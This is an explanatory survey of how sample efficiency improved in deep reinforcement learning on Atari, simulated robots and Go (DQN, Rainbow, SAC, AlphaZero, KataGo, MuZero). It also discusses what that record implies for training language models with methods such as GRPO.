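# Sample-efficiency progress in deep reinforcement learning and what it implies for language-model reinforcement learning

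## What sample efficiency is, in games and in language models

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer system by letting it act, scoring the results, and making well-scored behaviour more likely. Deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network to choose the actions. The method became widely known through games such as Atari titles, Go and StarCraft II, and AI companies now use it to train language models to solve problems in mathematics and programming. Both uses need a great deal of trial and error. A method is more sample-efficient if it needs less of this experience to reach a given level of skill. Over roughly a decade, researchers greatly reduced the experience that game-playing systems need, which raises the question of whether language-model training will improve at a similar rate.

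### The loop in Breakout and in a maths problem

In the Atari game Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. Researchers run such games in the Arcade Learning Environment, software that connects a learning system to dozens of Atari 2600 games. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes how the system receives an image of 210 by 160 pixels and picks an action, a joystick direction with or without a button press. The system then receives a new image and a reward, typically the change in the score.

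The state is everything that determines what can happen next: the positions of the ball and paddle, the ball's direction, and the remaining bricks. A single image does not show the ball's direction, so systems commonly receive several recent images stacked. The policy is the rule, here a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each state. A rollout is one complete attempt, from the first ball to the loss of the last life.

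An untrained policy moves the paddle more or less at random. Now and then the paddle meets the ball, a brick breaks and a reward arrives, but it arrives some time after the movement that earned it. Many methods deal with this delay by also learning a value function, an estimate of the total reward still to come from a given state:

V(s) = expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the future rewards, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. A state where the ball is heading for the paddle has a higher value than one where the ball has already passed it. If a movement leads to more reward than the value function predicted, training makes that movement more likely.

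The same terms apply to a language model asked how many positive divisors 360 has. The state is the question plus whatever the model has written so far. Each action is the next token, a word or part of a word. The rollout is the full answer, and a program gives a reward of 1 if the final number is 24 and 0 otherwise. Training on tasks whose answers a program can check is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

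The comparison between games and language models is inexact. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes how the usual language-model setup differs from standard RL. An Atari policy starts from random weights, while a language model has already learned from a large body of text. In the game, each action changes what the player faces next, but a language model's answer does not affect the next question, which comes from a fixed dataset. The reward usually comes once, for the whole response, so many implementations treat the response as a single action. Lambert is describing training on human preferences, where a learned model supplies the score. RLVR replaces that model with a checking program, but the other differences remain.

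### Fresh data and stored data

An on-policy method learns only from data that the current policy produced. Each update changes the policy slightly, so strictly speaking the method must then discard its old data. An off-policy method also learns from data produced by older versions of the policy or by different policies.

Off-policy learning usually relies on a replay buffer, a store of past experience that training batches can draw on more than once. Fedus, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020) define the relevant terms precisely in *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay*, using as their baseline the settings of DQN (Deep Q-Network), the system that brought deep RL to Atari. DQN's buffer holds the latest million transitions, each of which records one step of play. The replay ratio is the number of learning updates per new transition. DQN's ratio is 0.25, or one update for every four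 steps. Because each update draws a batch of 32 transitions, the average transition is used in eight updates.

Fedus and colleagues also measure the age of stored data, as the number of updates made since a transition was generated. In DQN, the oldest data in a full buffer is 250,000 updates old. They treat age as only a loose proxy for how off-policy the data is, because a policy that cycles among a few behaviors could produce old data that still resembles its current play.

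The corresponding term in language-model work is policy lag, the number of updates between the policy that wrote a response and the policy learning from it. Lambert notes that most of the algorithms in use are derived as on-policy methods but are slightly off-policy in practice. Lag appears when a trainer makes several updates on one batch, or when the machines that generate text run on weights a few updates old. The standard correction is to weight each action by the importance ratio, which is the probability the current policy gives the action divided by the probability the generating policy gave it. If the current model gives a token a probability of 0.3 and the older model gave it 0.2, the ratio is 1.5, so that token counts 50% more.

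The ratio can be wrong even at zero lag, because the software that generates text and the software that trains on it may compute different probabilities from identical weights (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026, *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*).

### Samples, computation and time

Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, defines an algorithm's sample efficiency as 1/S, where S is the number of samples it needs to reach a fixed score on a fixed task. Dorner prefers this to comparing scores at a fixed number of samples, because nobody knows whether twice the score means twice the skill, and a point may be much harder to gain at one level than at another. Reaching the same score with half the samples is easier to interpret. This measure also allows a doubling time, the period in which S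 falls by half, which Dorner estimates at 10 to 18 months for Atari.

Compute efficiency replaces S with the total computation needed to reach the score, including both generating samples and learning from them. Wall-clock time is how long the run takes. The three measures can rank the same methods differently. Suppose two methods reach the same score on the same game, each step of play takes one unit of computation, and each update takes ten.

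| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Steps needed | 10 million | 1 million |
| Updates per step | 0.25 | 8 |
| Total updates | 2.5 million | 8 million |
| Total computation | 35 million units | 81 million units |
| Time on one processor at 1,000 units a second | 9.7 hours | 22.5 hours |

Method B is ten times as sample-efficient as method A but uses more than twice the computation. If B's work can be spread over ten processors without loss, B finishes in two and a quarter hours, sooner than A, though its total computation does not fall. The ranking also depends on how many units each step takes. At 100 units a step, as might be the case with a slow simulator or a real robot, A needs 1,025 million units and B only 180 million.

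A language model has to use computation to write each sample, and this generation often takes more than half the time of a training step. A sample can also mean either a response or a token, so a method that needs half as many responses, each twice as long, saves nothing if one counts tokens. Gholipour and colleagues therefore measure efficiency by the resources needed to reach a target quality, which can fall because each rollout uses fewer resources or because learning requires fewer rollouts. Only 12 of the 80 methods they compare have reported gains of both kinds. Many published speed-ups for language models are thus little evidence about sample efficiency in Dorner's sense.

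### Frames, steps and scores on Atari

Atari papers report results in either frames or steps, which are easy to confuse. A frame is one image on the television screen and lasts a sixtieth of a second. A step is one decision by the policy, and most systems repeat each chosen action for four frames, so a step is usually four frames.

The traditional training run of 200 million frames is 50 million steps, or 38.6 days of continuous play. (Dorner mistakenly gives this as 38.6 hours.) The later low-data benchmark, Atari 100k, allows 100,000 steps on each of 26 games. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (2019) allowed exactly 102,400 steps, which is 409,600 frames or 114 minutes of play. The traditional budget is about 500 times larger, not the 2,000 times that comes from dividing 200 million frames by 100,000 steps without converting units.

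Raw scores differ wildly between games, so researchers rescale them. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* gives the formula for the human-normalised score:

(system's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

Random play has a normalised score of 0 and the human tester has a score of 1, or 100%. If random play earns 2 points in a game and the tester earns 30, a system that earns 16 has a normalised score of 0.5. The score has no upper limit, and it can be very large in games where the tester did only slightly better than random play. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) mentions two systems that score above 50 on the game *James Bond*, which is more than fifty times the tester's margin over random play.

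A few such games can dominate the mean across the suite. They have little effect on the median, but a system could score zero on nearly half the games without changing the median. Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of all runs and averages the rest.

The choice of summary statistic can reverse a ranking. *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025) includes results for several established algorithms on 56 games. DQN has a higher mean than PPO (9.49 to 4.47) and a slightly higher median (1.77 to 1.73), but PPO has a slightly higher interquartile mean (1.90 to 1.89).

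Chance also makes algorithms hard to compare, because most published Atari 100k results rested on three to five training runs per game. Agarwal and colleagues ran five algorithms 100 times each and found that dependable comparisons by median would take about 50 to 100 runs. Even with 100, two batches of runs of the same algorithm could differ by 20%. They warn that ignoring this uncertainty gives a false impression of fast progress. This applies to any estimate of long-run trends, including Dorner's, whose Atari series uses the median.

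*Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026) gives an example of trading computation for sample efficiency. It starts from BBF (Bigger, Better, Faster), a strong low-data Atari system, then trains five copies of BBF's network and averages their value estimates. On the same 100,000 steps per game, this raised the interquartile mean score from 0.84 to 0.96 but took about 8.11 times the GPU-hours. A single network widened to a similar total size used about 14 times as much computation as BBF and scored only 0.72, so extra computation alone does not explain the gain. Because the experiment compares scores at a fixed number of steps, it shows the direction of the change in 1/S but not its size.

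### One GRPO update

The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), now a common RL method for language models, in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An update starts with a prompt, such as the question about the divisors of 360. The current model writes a group of G different responses to it, and a checker (in DeepSeek's original version, a learned reward model) gives each response a reward r. The method then computes an advantage for each response, a measure of how much better it did than its siblings:

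A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose G is 8 and two responses are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct response has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every token receives its response's advantage. The update raises the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lowers the probability of tokens with negative ones. To keep the step small, the objective limits the benefit from moving the importance ratio far from 1, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference copy of the model.

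The older method, PPO (proximal policy optimisation), takes its baseline from a learned value function, typically a second network about as large as the model being trained. GRPO uses the group average instead, which removes the need for that network but requires more samples, since every prompt needs many responses. DeepSeek drew 64 responses per question and made a single update after each round of generation, which kept the data on-policy. Accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 46.8% to 51.7%.

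If all the responses in a group are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The model then learns nothing about the task from that group, although the responses take as much computation to generate as any others. *RePO* (2025) describes this as a particular problem when tasks are too easy or too hard, and when the model's answers have become too alike. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that all G independent attempts get the same reward is pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. At p = 0.5 and G = 8, that chance is under 1%. At p = 0.01 it is 92%, and with 64 attempts it is still 53%. A model's sample efficiency under GRPO therefore depends heavily on which problems it is given.

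Dividing by the standard deviation also gives extra weight to groups where most answers are right or most are wrong. When one answer in eight is correct, it gets an advantage of 2.65, but when four are correct, each gets only 1. Lambert discusses a variant that drops the division to remove this bias, but notes that this weakens the signal from hard problems where only one attempt succeeded.

### Games as a reference class

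A planner can estimate how long a new tunnel will take from how long earlier tunnels took. Those tunnels form a reference class, a set of past cases used to estimate how a new case will go. But every case belongs to many classes, and each class may give a different estimate. The tunnel is also a public project, a project in its city and a job for its contractor. Similarly, RL on language models belongs with both RL on games and machine learning in general, and it has a short record of its own.

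Games are a good reference class for language models to the extent that sample efficiency improves for the same reasons in both. Both fields use the same reinforcement learning loop, and both use PPO. If gains in games came from reusing old data, planning ahead, exploring better and training at larger scale, and if those techniques also work on language models and have not yet been fully exploited there, then the rate of progress in games is informative about the rate to expect in language models.

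The comparison is weaker because language models start out pretrained. A new Atari policy has to learn to interpret the screen before it can play well, and BBF owes part of its efficiency to an extra training task that speeds this up. A language model can already read the question, so that source of improvement may be used up. Progress is also harder to measure in language models. The Atari games have stayed the same for over a decade, so S can be compared across years. Language-model researchers keep changing the base model, and if a newer one reaches a given score after fewer rollouts, the cause may be its pretraining rather than an advance in RL.

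The comparison with games is closer when a language model uses tools than when it answers a single maths question. With tools, the model acts, sees the result and acts again, so its earlier actions affect what it faces next, as they do in Breakout.

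## 2013–2018: Learning from stored experience, from DQN to Rainbow and SAC

DQN, which DeepMind developed between 2013 and 2015, learned to play Atari games by storing its experience and training on it repeatedly. Over the next three years, researchers found ways to learn more from the same stored data and adapted the approach to simulated robots.

### How DQN learns

DQN trains a network to estimate Q(s, a), the expected total discounted reward from taking action a in state s and playing as well as possible afterwards. To play, the system picks the action with the highest estimate. The network takes in the last four images, converted to greyscale and shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, and outputs one estimate for each joystick action.

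The estimates improve through Q-learning, a method from 1989. After taking action a in state s, the system knows the reward r and the next state s′, so it can form a better-informed estimate, the target:

y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. Suppose that in Breakout the network estimates the value of moving left at 1.5. The move earns no immediate reward, but the best action in the next state has an estimated value of 2, and γ is 0.99, so the target is 0.99 × 2 = 1.98. The update adjusts the network's weights to reduce the gap of 0.48, called the temporal-difference error. Over many updates, the reward for breaking a brick spreads back into the estimated values of the earlier movements that led to it.

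The target is calculated using the best next action, regardless of which action the system actually took. This makes Q-learning off-policy, so a transition remains useful after the policy that produced it has changed.

Q-learning with neural networks had a poor reputation because the value estimates could grow without limit. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) addressed this with a replay buffer, an idea from 1992. The buffer stores past transitions, and the network trains on random batches of them, so each transition can serve in several updates. Random batches also avoid training on long runs of nearly identical images. Because the buffer mixes data from many past policies, it dampens a feedback loop in which a network that comes to favour moving left collects data mostly from the left of the screen and can get stuck there. Only the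 reuse of transitions saves samples directly, while the other two effects make learning stable enough to work at all.

This first version played seven games. It beat earlier learning methods on six of them and a human expert on three.

In the 2015 version, DeepMind computed the targets with a target network, a frozen copy of the main network that it updated with the latest weights at long intervals. In the first version, the same network produced both the estimate and the target. Successive screens look alike, so an update that raised Q(s, a) often raised the values in the next state too, and the target moved away as the estimate approached it.

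DeepMind tested the two parts separately on five games. Brunskill (2022), in *Lecture 6*, gives the scores:

| Game | Neither | Target network only | Replay only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 3 | 10 | 241 | 317 |
| Enduro | 29 | 141 | 831 | 1,006 |
| River Raid | 1,453 | 2,868 | 4,102 | 7,447 |
| Seaquest | 275 | 1,003 | 823 | 2,894 |
| Space Invaders | 302 | 373 | 826 | 1,089 |

Replay made a larger difference than the target network on every game except Seaquest. Without either, the deep network scored lower than a linear model on three of the five games and about the same on the other two. Brunskill notes that the target network doubles the memory needed for weights but not the computation.

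The 2015 DQN system learned 49 games, with a separate network for each but the same settings throughout. Each run lasted 200 million frames, or 50 million steps of four frames each. The network was updated every four steps, for a total of 12.5 million updates. The professional tester whose scores define human level had practised each game for about two hours, roughly 1/460 of DQN's playing time.

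### Six improvements to DQN

*Rainbow* (2017) combined six additions to DQN. DeepMind researchers had published five of them since 2015. The sixth, the n-step return, was much older.

Double Q-learning corrects an upward bias in the Q-learning target. Suppose four actions are each worth exactly 1, and the network estimates them at 0.7, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.3. The estimates average 1, but the target uses the maximum, 1.3, so it is too high. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, found substantial overestimates of this kind in DQN on some Atari games. Their Double DQN picks the next action with the current network but takes that action's value from the target network, which may not share the error.

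Double DQN only partly corrects overestimation, because its target network is an old copy of the current one and the two tend to make similar mistakes. *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) trained two value functions instead and beat Double DQN on 47 of 57 games. A lower replay ratio helped keep the method stable.

Prioritised replay changes which transitions the system reuses. DQN draws them all with equal probability, though many have little left to teach. Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, made the probability of drawing transition i depend on its most recent temporal-difference error δ:

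P(i) = pᵢ^α / Σ pₖ^α, with pᵢ = |δᵢ| + a small constant

"Prioritized Experience Replay" sets the exponent α to 0.6, so a transition with an error of 0.48 is drawn about five times as often as one with an error of 0.03. Drawing high-error transitions more often distorts the average the network is learning, so the method gives those transitions smaller updates. This correction starts out partial and is complete by the end of training.

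Schaul and colleagues illustrate the potential gain from prioritised replay with an artificial task in which one wrong action ends the attempt and only a full sequence of n right actions earns a reward. Random play succeeds with probability 2⁻ⁿ, or once in 65,536 attempts when n is 16. The replay buffer therefore holds very few successes among many near-identical failures. An idealised system that always replayed the most useful transition learned exponentially faster than one that replayed transitions at random. Real systems cannot identify that transition, but they can use the temporal-difference error as a workable substitute. On Atari, adding prioritised replay to DQN raised the score on 41 of 49 games.

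An n-step return replaces the single reward in the target with several. Rainbow uses three:

y = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³ max Q(s‴, a′)

Here s‴ is the state three steps later. If a reward arrives 60 steps after the action that earned it, propagating the reward's effect back to that action takes at least 60 successive updates with one-step targets and 20 with three-step targets. The drawback is that r₂ and r₃ depend on actions an older policy chose, which the current policy might not repeat. Rainbow does not correct for this.

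The remaining additions change the network. A duelling network estimates the value of the state and the relative advantage of each action separately, then adds them, so experience with one action improves the estimates for all. A distributional network predicts the probability of each of 51 possible levels of future reward instead of only the average. A noisy network adds random noise to its weights and learns how much to add. This replaces DQN's method of exploring, which is to take a random action a fixed fraction of the time.

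### What Rainbow gained, and from what

Rainbow reached DQN's final median score after about 7 million frames, compared with DQN's 200 million. After 44 million frames it had passed the best final score of every earlier system in the comparison. By the end of training its median human-normalised score was 223%, against 79% for DQN.

Comparing the 7 million frames with DQN's full 200 million gives a nearly 29-fold gain in sample efficiency in under three years, which is probably an overestimate. Dorner observes that DQN's training curve shows little sign that more training would have helped. If the curve had flattened well before 200 million frames, DQN needed fewer samples to reach its final score than the full run used.

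Rainbow achieved this with the same replay ratio, or number of updates per sample, as DQN. Its 7 million frames therefore required about 440,000 updates instead of 12.5 million, and computation fell almost as steeply as the number of samples. According to *Rainbow*, those frames took less than ten hours on one graphics processor, while a full run took about ten days. All these systems reused stored data, but the gains after 2015 came mainly from learning more from each use of it.

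The Rainbow paper tested each addition by removing it from the full agent. Removing prioritised replay or n-step returns hurt performance most, both early in training and overall. Removing distributional values had the next largest effect, but only after about 40 million frames. Removing noisy networks caused a smaller loss. Removing duelling networks or double Q-learning hardly changed the median score, although scores on individual games rose or fell. Double Q-learning may have had little left to correct, because Rainbow's distribution covers only returns between −10 and 10, which limits overestimates.

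This kind of experiment measures what a component adds when the other five are present, so its results may not hold in another system. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites later work by Obando-Ceron and Castro, who found that the components can interact differently on smaller benchmarks.

Fedus and colleagues found that a larger replay buffer helped only when the agent used n-step returns. When they enlarged the buffer from 1 million to 10 million transitions at a fixed replay ratio, a simplified Rainbow with only some of the six additions improved by 28.7%, but DQN improved by just 0.1%. They then added components to DQN one at a time, and only n-step returns enabled it to benefit from the larger buffer. Removing n-step returns from Rainbow eliminated its improvement. Prioritised replay made no significant difference, although one might expect it to help most when there is more data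 to search.

It is surprising that a larger buffer helps agents that use uncorrected n-step returns, because it contains older data, for which these returns are least justified in theory. Fedus and colleagues found that noise partly explains the benefit. A target that adds up several rewards varies more than one that uses a single reward, and a larger, more diverse buffer may steady learning. When they made the games less random, the benefit shrank but did not disappear.

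In the same study, Fedus and colleagues varied the amount of fresh experience on 14 games while keeping the buffer size and total number of updates fixed. Rainbow's median result was 57% worse with a tenth of the usual amount and only 17% better with ten times the usual amount. Newer data generally helped, but with a very large buffer, keeping only recent data hurt performance on *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, where rewards are rare and the newest policies may never find one.

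### An uneven pace

Progress on Atari came in bursts. Double DQN, prioritised replay and duelling networks all appeared in the last four months of 2015. The next notable advance, the distributional system C51, came in mid-2017, and Dorner finds that it needed only slightly fewer samples than the best duelling system from more than a year and a half earlier. Dorner suggests that researchers had used up the easy improvements in 2015 and needed a new idea before they could find more. Distributional values seem to have been that idea, since refinements and combinations, including Rainbow, followed within months. A doubling time fitted to these years therefore averages over a period of almost no progress from early 2016 to mid-2017.

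Anyone comparing scores across papers could also mistake a change in testing procedure for progress. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) retrained Rainbow under the stricter rules that Machado and colleagues had proposed, in which the game sometimes repeats the previous action at random, the system gets no signal when it loses a life, and it must choose from all 18 joystick actions even if a game uses fewer. The study scored systems against human world records instead of a single tester's scores. On that scale, the stricter rules lowered Rainbow's median from 4.20% to 2.61%. This drop of 1.59 percentage points is nearly as large as the 1.8 points that separated DQN from Rainbow when both followed the same procedure.

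### Simulated robots

A robot's motors accept any force within a range, so there is no short list of actions over which to take the maximum in the Q-learning target. DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), which DeepMind introduced in 2015, solves this with a second network. One network, the critic, estimates Q(s, a) as before. The other, the actor, outputs an action, and training shifts that action in whatever direction the critic predicts will raise the value. The target becomes

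y = r + γQ(s′, μ(s′))

where μ(s′) is the actor's choice in the next state. DDPG retained DQN's replay buffer and used slowly updated copies of both networks to compute targets.

Like DQN, DDPG tended to overestimate action values, because the actor learns to choose actions the critic rates highly, including those it rates highly by mistake. TD3 (twin delayed DDPG, 2018) trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates in the target. It also updates the actor less often than the critics, so that their estimates can settle, and adds a little noise to the action in the target, so that the actor cannot exploit a narrow spike in those estimates.

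SAC (soft actor-critic), also from 2018, uses two critics as well but changes the objective. It maximises the expected sum of

r + αH(π(·|s))

at each step, with later steps discounted as usual. H is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how random its choice of action is in state s, and α sets how much randomness is worth relative to reward. If two ways of moving a leg work equally well, SAC gains by continuing to use both. It therefore keeps exploring during training instead of settling early on one habit, and it needs no separate rule for when to act at random.

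The main alternatives were on-policy methods such as PPO and its predecessor TRPO (trust region policy optimisation). With common settings, PPO collects a few thousand steps, trains on them about ten times and discards them. SAC makes one update per step, on a batch of 256 transitions from a buffer that holds up to a million, so it uses the average transition about 256 times, compared with eight for DQN. Stanford's deep RL course lists better sample efficiency than on-policy methods as an advantage of Q-learning. Because the extra updates take computation, SAC's advantage is clearest on a physical robot, where each step takes real time and adds wear to the machine.

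Sample efficiency improved about as fast in continuous control as on Atari. In HalfCheetah, a standard continuous-control task, a simulated two-legged runner earns points for speed. Dorner estimates that the number of samples needed to score 2,000 on HalfCheetah halved about every nine months, compared with every 11 months for matching DQN on Atari.

Methods did not transfer easily between Atari and continuous control, even though both fields relied on replay. *CALE* (Farebrother and Castro, 2024) gave the Atari games a continuous joystick so that SAC could play them. After 200 million frames, SAC scored far below DQN overall, although it did better on a few games, including *Asteroids* and *Bowling*. With only 100,000 steps each, it also did much worse than a version of Rainbow retuned for small amounts of data. A version of SAC that used the ordinary joystick actions scored even lower.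 Farebrother and Castro think the most likely reason is that researchers had tuned the DQN family, but not SAC, for Atari. If so, some of the sample efficiency measured on a benchmark comes from years of tuning to that benchmark, which a new field would have to repeat.

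## 2016–2020: Planning and self-play, from AlphaGo Zero to MuZero

DQN and its successors learned from past play. Between 2016 and 2020, DeepMind built systems that also searched through possible continuations before each move, and it trained their networks to reproduce the results of that search.

### How search improves a policy

Go has about 250 legal moves in a typical position, too many for exhaustive search, and programmers had never found a reliable formula for judging who is ahead. AlphaGo, DeepMind's 2016 system, used neural networks to suggest moves and judge positions. It learned from 30 million positions in expert human games, then from playing against itself, and beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026). Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. Its single network took in a position and output a probability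 for each move, called the prior, and an estimate of who would win.

AlphaGo Zero improves on the network's first impression with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position that is not yet there. The network evaluates the new position, and the search adds the result to a running average for every move on the path. At each step down, the simulation takes the move a with the highest value of

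Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the average value found so far after move a, and P(a) is the move's prior. N(a) is the number of simulations that have tried the move, N is the total for all moves from that position, and c is a constant. The search therefore favors a move if it has turned out well, or if the network rates it highly and it has seldom been tried.

When the search ends, the system chooses its move according to the visit counts N(a). The counts also become a training target. If 63 of 100 simulations tried a move, the target probability π for that move is 0.63. Training adjusts the network's probabilities p and its value estimate v to reduce

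(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

where z is the final result of the game, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. (The full formula also penalises large weights.) A game supplies only one result, but the search supplies a target for every legal move in every position it examines.

Suppose a position has two legal moves, and the network gives A a prior of 80% and B only 20%. B is in fact better. The search finds an average winning chance of 0.7 after B and 0.5 after A, and for simplicity these averages stay constant. Let c be 1.1. After one simulation of each move, A scores 0.5 + 0.62 = 1.12 and B scores 0.7 + 0.16 = 0.86, so A gets the next simulation. Once A has had four simulations and B one, the scores are 0.89 and 0.95, and B gets its turn. As the search continues, B's share grows:

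| | Move A | Move B |
|---|---|---|
| Network's prior | 80% | 20% |
| Share of 20 simulations | 60% | 40% |
| Share of 100 simulations | 37% | 63% |
| Share of 800 simulations | 15% | 85% |

If training on the 100-simulation target raises the network's prior for B to 63%, another search of the same length will give B 86%. Training moves the network toward the search's result, and the better network makes the next search stronger. The loop works only if the value estimates are roughly right, since a search that wrongly favored A would reinforce the mistake. The results of finished games gradually correct such errors.

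*Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020) gives a mathematical reason why visit counts make good training targets. They approximate the policy that maximises expected value minus a penalty for moving away from the prior. TRPO, the on-policy method that preceded PPO, is also a regularised policy optimisation method. Unlike TRPO, tree search estimates the value of moves the system never plays.

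### The falling cost of strong Go play

AlphaGo Zero reached superhuman strength in a couple of days and about five million games of self-play, according to a summary of *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, and it beat the earlier AlphaGo 100–0. Less than two months later, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) presented AlphaZero, which learned Go, chess and shogi with nearly identical settings. For Go, 5,000 of Google's TPU chips generated 21 million games in 34 hours, with 800 simulations per move. AlphaZero then won 60 games to 40 against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days.

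Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, estimate that AlphaZero needed 8 times less computation than AlphaGo Zero to reach the same strength. They start from an earlier OpenAI estimate that AlphaZero's whole training run used 4.4 times less computation than AlphaGo Zero's. AlphaZero matched AlphaGo Zero after 390,000 of its 700,000 training steps, which raises the factor to 4.4 × 700,000 / 390,000, or about 7.9.

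The arithmetic is correct, but the inputs are less certain. DeepMind also trained a stronger AlphaGo Zero for 40 days, and Hernandez and Brown do not specify which version they mean. If the 4.4 figure comes from the 40-day run and the 390,000 steps from matching the three-day version, the true gain was smaller. Hernandez and Brown also spread the gain over a year, although the two papers appeared within two months of each other, and this gives a doubling time of four months. They caution that a short burst of work by one research group is not comparable to their longer trends, such as the 16-month doubling time for image recognition.

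AlphaZero was more compute-efficient than AlphaGo Zero but not more sample-efficient. At the pace of the 2017 run, 390,000 training steps correspond to almost 12 million games, more than twice AlphaGo Zero's five million. One likely reason is that AlphaGo Zero turned each position into eight by rotating and reflecting the board. AlphaZero didn't do this because chess and shogi lack those symmetries.

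Facebook's open-source replication, ELF OpenGo, trained on 2,000 GPUs for about two weeks. *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020) notes that it beat professional players. Wu (2019) introduced KataGo in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*. KataGo surpassed ELF after 19 days on about 27 GPUs of the same type, which is 1.4 GPU-years compared with about 74 for ELF, or 53 times less. Wu also estimated each system's self-play computation from the size of its networks and the number of positions they evaluated, and again found a factor of about 50.

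The 50-fold reduction is therefore valid as a comparison with ELF, but ELF may have been an easy baseline to beat. Wu found a reduction of about 10-fold relative to Leela Zero, a volunteer project that trained over several years. The figures for Leela Zero's compute are only rough estimates, and Wu did not count the compute used to generate the games from ELF's networks that Leela Zero sometimes trained on.

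To find out where KataGo's savings came from, Wu repeated the first two days of training with one technique removed at a time. The table shows how much more training each reduced version needed to reach the same strength.

| Technique removed | Extra training needed |
|---|---|
| Varying the length of searches | 1.37 times |
| Forcing some exploration, then removing it from the targets | 1.25 times |
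| Network layers that pool information from the whole board | 1.60 times |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 1.30 times |
| Predicting the final score and who owns each point | 1.65 times |
| Go-specific inputs and shortcuts | 1.55 times |

Varying search length helps because the network's two outputs need different training data. The value estimate learns from one result per game, so it benefits from many quick games. The move probabilities need long searches, because a short search rarely departs far from the prior. KataGo ran a full search on a quarter of its turns, trained only on those turns, and used short searches for the rest.

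Predicting who owns each point gives the network more precise feedback than the game's result alone, because the final territory shows which parts of the board it misjudged. Wu suggests that the same approach should help wherever a result is the sum of smaller results that a system can predict separately.

The six factors multiply to 9.1, which leaves a factor of about 5.5 unexplained. Wu thinks the techniques helped more over a full run, because the benefits of several were still growing when the two-day tests ended. He also attributes some of the gap to differences in infrastructure and implementation. Two other differences probably contributed. KataGo began with a network that took about 24 times less compute to run than its final one, and even late in training it averaged about 400 simulations per move, compared with ELF's 1,600.

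The four general techniques account for a factor of 3.6 and the two Go-specific ones for 2.6, so much of the measured saving might transfer to other problems. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) cautions that the saving depends on the game, because the best way to divide computation between finishing games and searching more positions may differ between chess and Go, whose games are long.

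KataGo trained on 4.2 million games, close to AlphaGo Zero's five million. The two did not reach exactly the same strength, but Go systems seem to have needed much less compute to train because each game took less compute to generate, not because they needed many fewer games. KataGo's developers later used this efficiency to build stronger players. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that later networks trained for over 15,000 processor-days, about 29 times as long as the original run.

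### Exchanging training for search

A system can become stronger by training longer or by searching longer before each move. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much of one can replace the other in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect opposite sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style models on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9, then varied how many positions each searched when playing.

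On the largest board, training with ten times as much computation reduced the search needed for the same strength of play by a factor of about fifteen. For example, a system that searched 150 positions per move could have played equally well by searching about 10 with the extra training. More training can't reduce the search below a single position. Longer training uses less total computation if the system will play many games, while longer search uses less if it will play only a few.

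Jones had expected search to take much less compute than training. The paper suggests the two are so close because search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play across all the positions that might arise.

Strength also rose predictably with training. In the range where models were improving, each tenfold increase in computation added about 500 points on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against one another. A player with twice its opponent's computation won roughly two-thirds of games. Adding one row and one column to the board multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by seven.

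Such scaling laws can show how large a network should be for a given amount of compute. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) fitted a similar law to Connect Four and Pentago and applied it to DeepMind's systems. If the law holds for Go, chess and shogi, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero could have played better with networks up to 100 times larger and the same training time. The paper warns that those games may scale differently.

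It also points out that both systems improved very little late in training, so comparisons with their full training runs may exaggerate later progress, as with DQN on Atari.

### MuZero

AlphaZero used the rules of the game in three ways during its search: to work out the position after each move, to rule out illegal moves, and to recognise when the game was over. Most real problems do not come with such rules. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced them with a world model, a learned predictor of what the environment does next. Their system, MuZero, has three parts:

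- The representation function turns recent observations, such as 32 Atari frames, into an internal state s⁰.
- The dynamics function takes an internal state and a possible action, and predicts the reward and the next internal state.
- The prediction function takes an internal state and estimates the move probabilities and the value, as AlphaZero's network did.

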